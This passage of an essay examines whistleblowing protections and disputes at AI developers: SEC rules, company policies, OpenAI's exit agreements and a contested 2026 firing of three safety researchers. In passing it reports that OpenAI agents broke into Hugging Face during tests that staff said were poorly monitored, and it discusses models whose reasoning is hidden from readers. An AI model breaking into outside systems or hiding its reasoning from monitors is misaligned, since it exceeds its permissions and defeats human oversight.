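Securities law may become more useful to AI staff as their employers sell shares. If a developer tells investors that a risk is small and a researcher has good evidence that it isn't, she might be able to report this to the SEC, with the protection and possible reward that Dodd-Frank offers. But this would only cover statements that matter to investors, which leaves out many dangers to the public.

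### Company policies and company lawyers

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, compared seven leading developers in its *AI Safety Index* and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy lets employees take a concern to a manager, human resources, the legal department or an anonymous hotline. OpenAI promises not to retaliate and says its agreements don't stop anyone from going to the government.

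Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also promises in the policy that no non-disparagement clause (an agreement not to criticise the company) will stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Earlier, in July 2024, Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past agreements had been unclear and said Anthropic wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise a safety concern.

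A reporting channel that covers only policy breaches might not help the researcher much, because her lead's choice of the milder word may not break any rule. OpenAI's broader policy would let her complain about it, but her complaint might well go to the company's lawyers.

Lawyers are a sensible choice for this job because they can recognise a breach of the law, usually don't report to the manager in question, and know the risks of a cover-up. But they act for the company, not the employee. Since the Supreme Court's 1981 ruling in a case about the drug maker Upjohn, it has been clear that the company holds the legal privilege over lawyers' interviews with employees, which is the right to keep them out of court. The researcher can still tell a regulator what she saw, but if the lawyers investigate and conclude that she was right, the company may be able to keep their conclusion secret. Her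 report also gives the company early warning of a possible claim. An audit unit that answers to the board would be a safer recipient.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI published its policy a few months after a scandal. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly.

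Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within days of the publicity, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo therefore kept his, though he had had very little help from the law.

Kokotajlo's case gives some idea of the losses a reward would have to offset. SB 53 offers informants no money. If it paid them 30% of a fine, the highest share the SEC pays, the most anyone could receive for a single breach would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

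In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred staff from criticising them over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. California's SB 53 requires something like the anonymous route to the board.

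A route to the board helps only if the board can act on what it hears. Transformer describes how OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 after he allegedly misled them. Ilya Sutskever, then a senior scientist at the company, had reportedly compiled 20 examples of misleading behaviour. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he returned. A later investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but the Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

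Warnings can also reach the right people through the ordinary reporting line and change nothing. According to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This was months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship models on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) covers the letter, which also complains that OpenAI left the warnings out of an earlier reply to one of the members. On the day they sent the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on records of the attack, had raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. It is easier to build a monitor for an attack that has already happened, but the result suggests that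 the two employees' concern was valid.

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints reporting from the Wall Street Journal.

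That summer, Balesni had been arguing that companies should not build models whose written reasoning people can no longer read. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says he showed Greenblatt his own version, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also worked on that investigation, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

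On 1 September, The Information published a story claiming that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

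The two sides agree on little else.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety advocacy and work with outside safety groups | Breaches of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | Part of their jobs and within the norms of the time | Signal was not an approved channel, but it wasn't the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | Granted for recruiting. She asked for its removal, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it | No objection to the access itself |
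| Confidential information | Never shared outside the company | Mishandled more than once, and not only with an outside evaluator |
| Explanation given | Spoken, short on detail, nothing in writing | Personnel matters are generally private |

Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but Korbak says "talking to METR was my job". In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) quotes in full, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety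 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to settle this. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the researchers allegedly mishandled or who received it. The researchers deny being The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies leaking to the publication. The messages that might have cleared or incriminated them were deleted automatically.

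Some of the evidence favours OpenAI's account. There was a real leak to investigate. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow AI development, so signing it was evidently not enough to get someone fired. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but in November the company gave METR a new, if narrow, assignment.

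On the other hand, Korbak had been complaining inside the company that METR would not get enough access, and all three had been unusually outspoken. Wang says she was told the reason was the email access, yet OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves what it objected to unclear. OpenAI has had similar disputes before. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he says the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 it fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Several disputed cases are more suspicious than one, but critics are also more likely to remember a dismissal when the person had spoken out beforehand.

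SB 53 might not decide the matter either. The three researchers probably count as protected employees, and the law would protect complaints to their superiors about a catastrophic danger, but not contact with Greenblatt or METR. A lawsuit could still be informative. If the researchers showed that protected complaints probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons in court.

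### Why colleagues may fall silent whoever is right

The people still at OpenAI have to decide how to behave without knowing what happened. They see three outspoken colleagues leave in one afternoon and hear that the departures had something to do with outside safety groups. They would see the same thing if the company had an excellent reason that it can't disclose.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that her company retaliates against people who raise concerns. She thinks the chance of dismissals like these in a given year is 40% at a company that retaliates and 10% at one that doesn't. After the dismissals, she should raise her estimate to 50%, whether or not the three researchers did anything wrong. If her chance of losing her job over a contested disclosure is 30% at a company that retaliates and 2% at one that doesn't, the risk she sees rises from 7.6% to 16%. With $2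 million in shares at stake, the expected cost of speaking up rises from about $150,000 to $320,000.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, and the frightened ones were the most likely to have called him. But Mowshowitz made much the same argument on his blog, thezvi, without taking the researchers' account as proven. He wrote that "speech will be chilled" whatever had happened, and that OpenAI's assurances were weak evidence by themselves because the company would have given the same ones either way.

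The loss would weaken other checks too. The board would hear about fewer problems and have less reason to feel reassured when it heard of none. In the earlier example of the five-link chain, there was a 3.6% chance of a hidden problem when neither the chain nor a second channel that caught half of all problems reported one. If fear halved the share that the second channel catches, the chance would rise to 5.3%.

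Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, because conduct that was normal one month seemed to be grounds for dismissal the next. Clear rules would help whichever account is true, because an approved channel that kept its messages would have let either the researchers prove their innocence or OpenAI prove its case.

### Secrets, mistakes and candour

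Companies have fair objections. Staff who can take findings outside can also take out trade secrets, and even a well-meant leak does damage. The researchers themselves say that The Information's story undermined their work on an agreement between companies. Since 2016, American law has partly addressed the problem of trade secrets by making people immune from claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. That immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that is still legal, or talking to METR. But many reports don't need to reveal any secrets. The researcher could tell a regulator that somebody had changed "meaningful" to "minor" without explaining how the model works or what it said about the pathogen.

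An employee may also be wrong. She knows her own test well but may not know about three others that had mild results, which her lead may have taken into account. In its 2023 financial year, the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and paid awards to 68 people. The awards mostly concern older tips, so the figures don't give a success rate, but most tips lead to no award. Any organization that takes reports about AI would need enough technical staff to sort them, and it should hear the company's side before acting.

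Some informants want a reward, hold a grudge, or hope to make a deserved dismissal look like revenge. Rewards that grow with the size of the penalty may tempt someone to wait while a problem gets worse. But the evidence that money attracts false accusations is weaker than one might expect. Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked for a higher rate of frivolous lawsuits in health care, where the rewards were largest, and didn't find one. A grudge is a reason to check an informant's evidence carefully, but her motive doesn't change what is in the logs she points to.

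The worry about candour inside the company is harder to answer. If anything said in a meeting might end up with the attorney general, people will put less in writing, invite fewer colleagues and speak more vaguely. A team lead might stop asking for early, half-formed results, which are often the most useful ones for safety. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is at an AI developer. The SEC's figures are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that insiders seldom go straight to the authorities, so a manager who deals properly with a complaint has less to fear from an outside channel. Candour also depends on how the channel is designed. Pilots write frankly to NASA partly because it removes their names and has no power over them. A right to tell the press anything at any time would probably make colleagues much warier of one another. A company that searches its employees' phones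 also gives them reason to be guarded.
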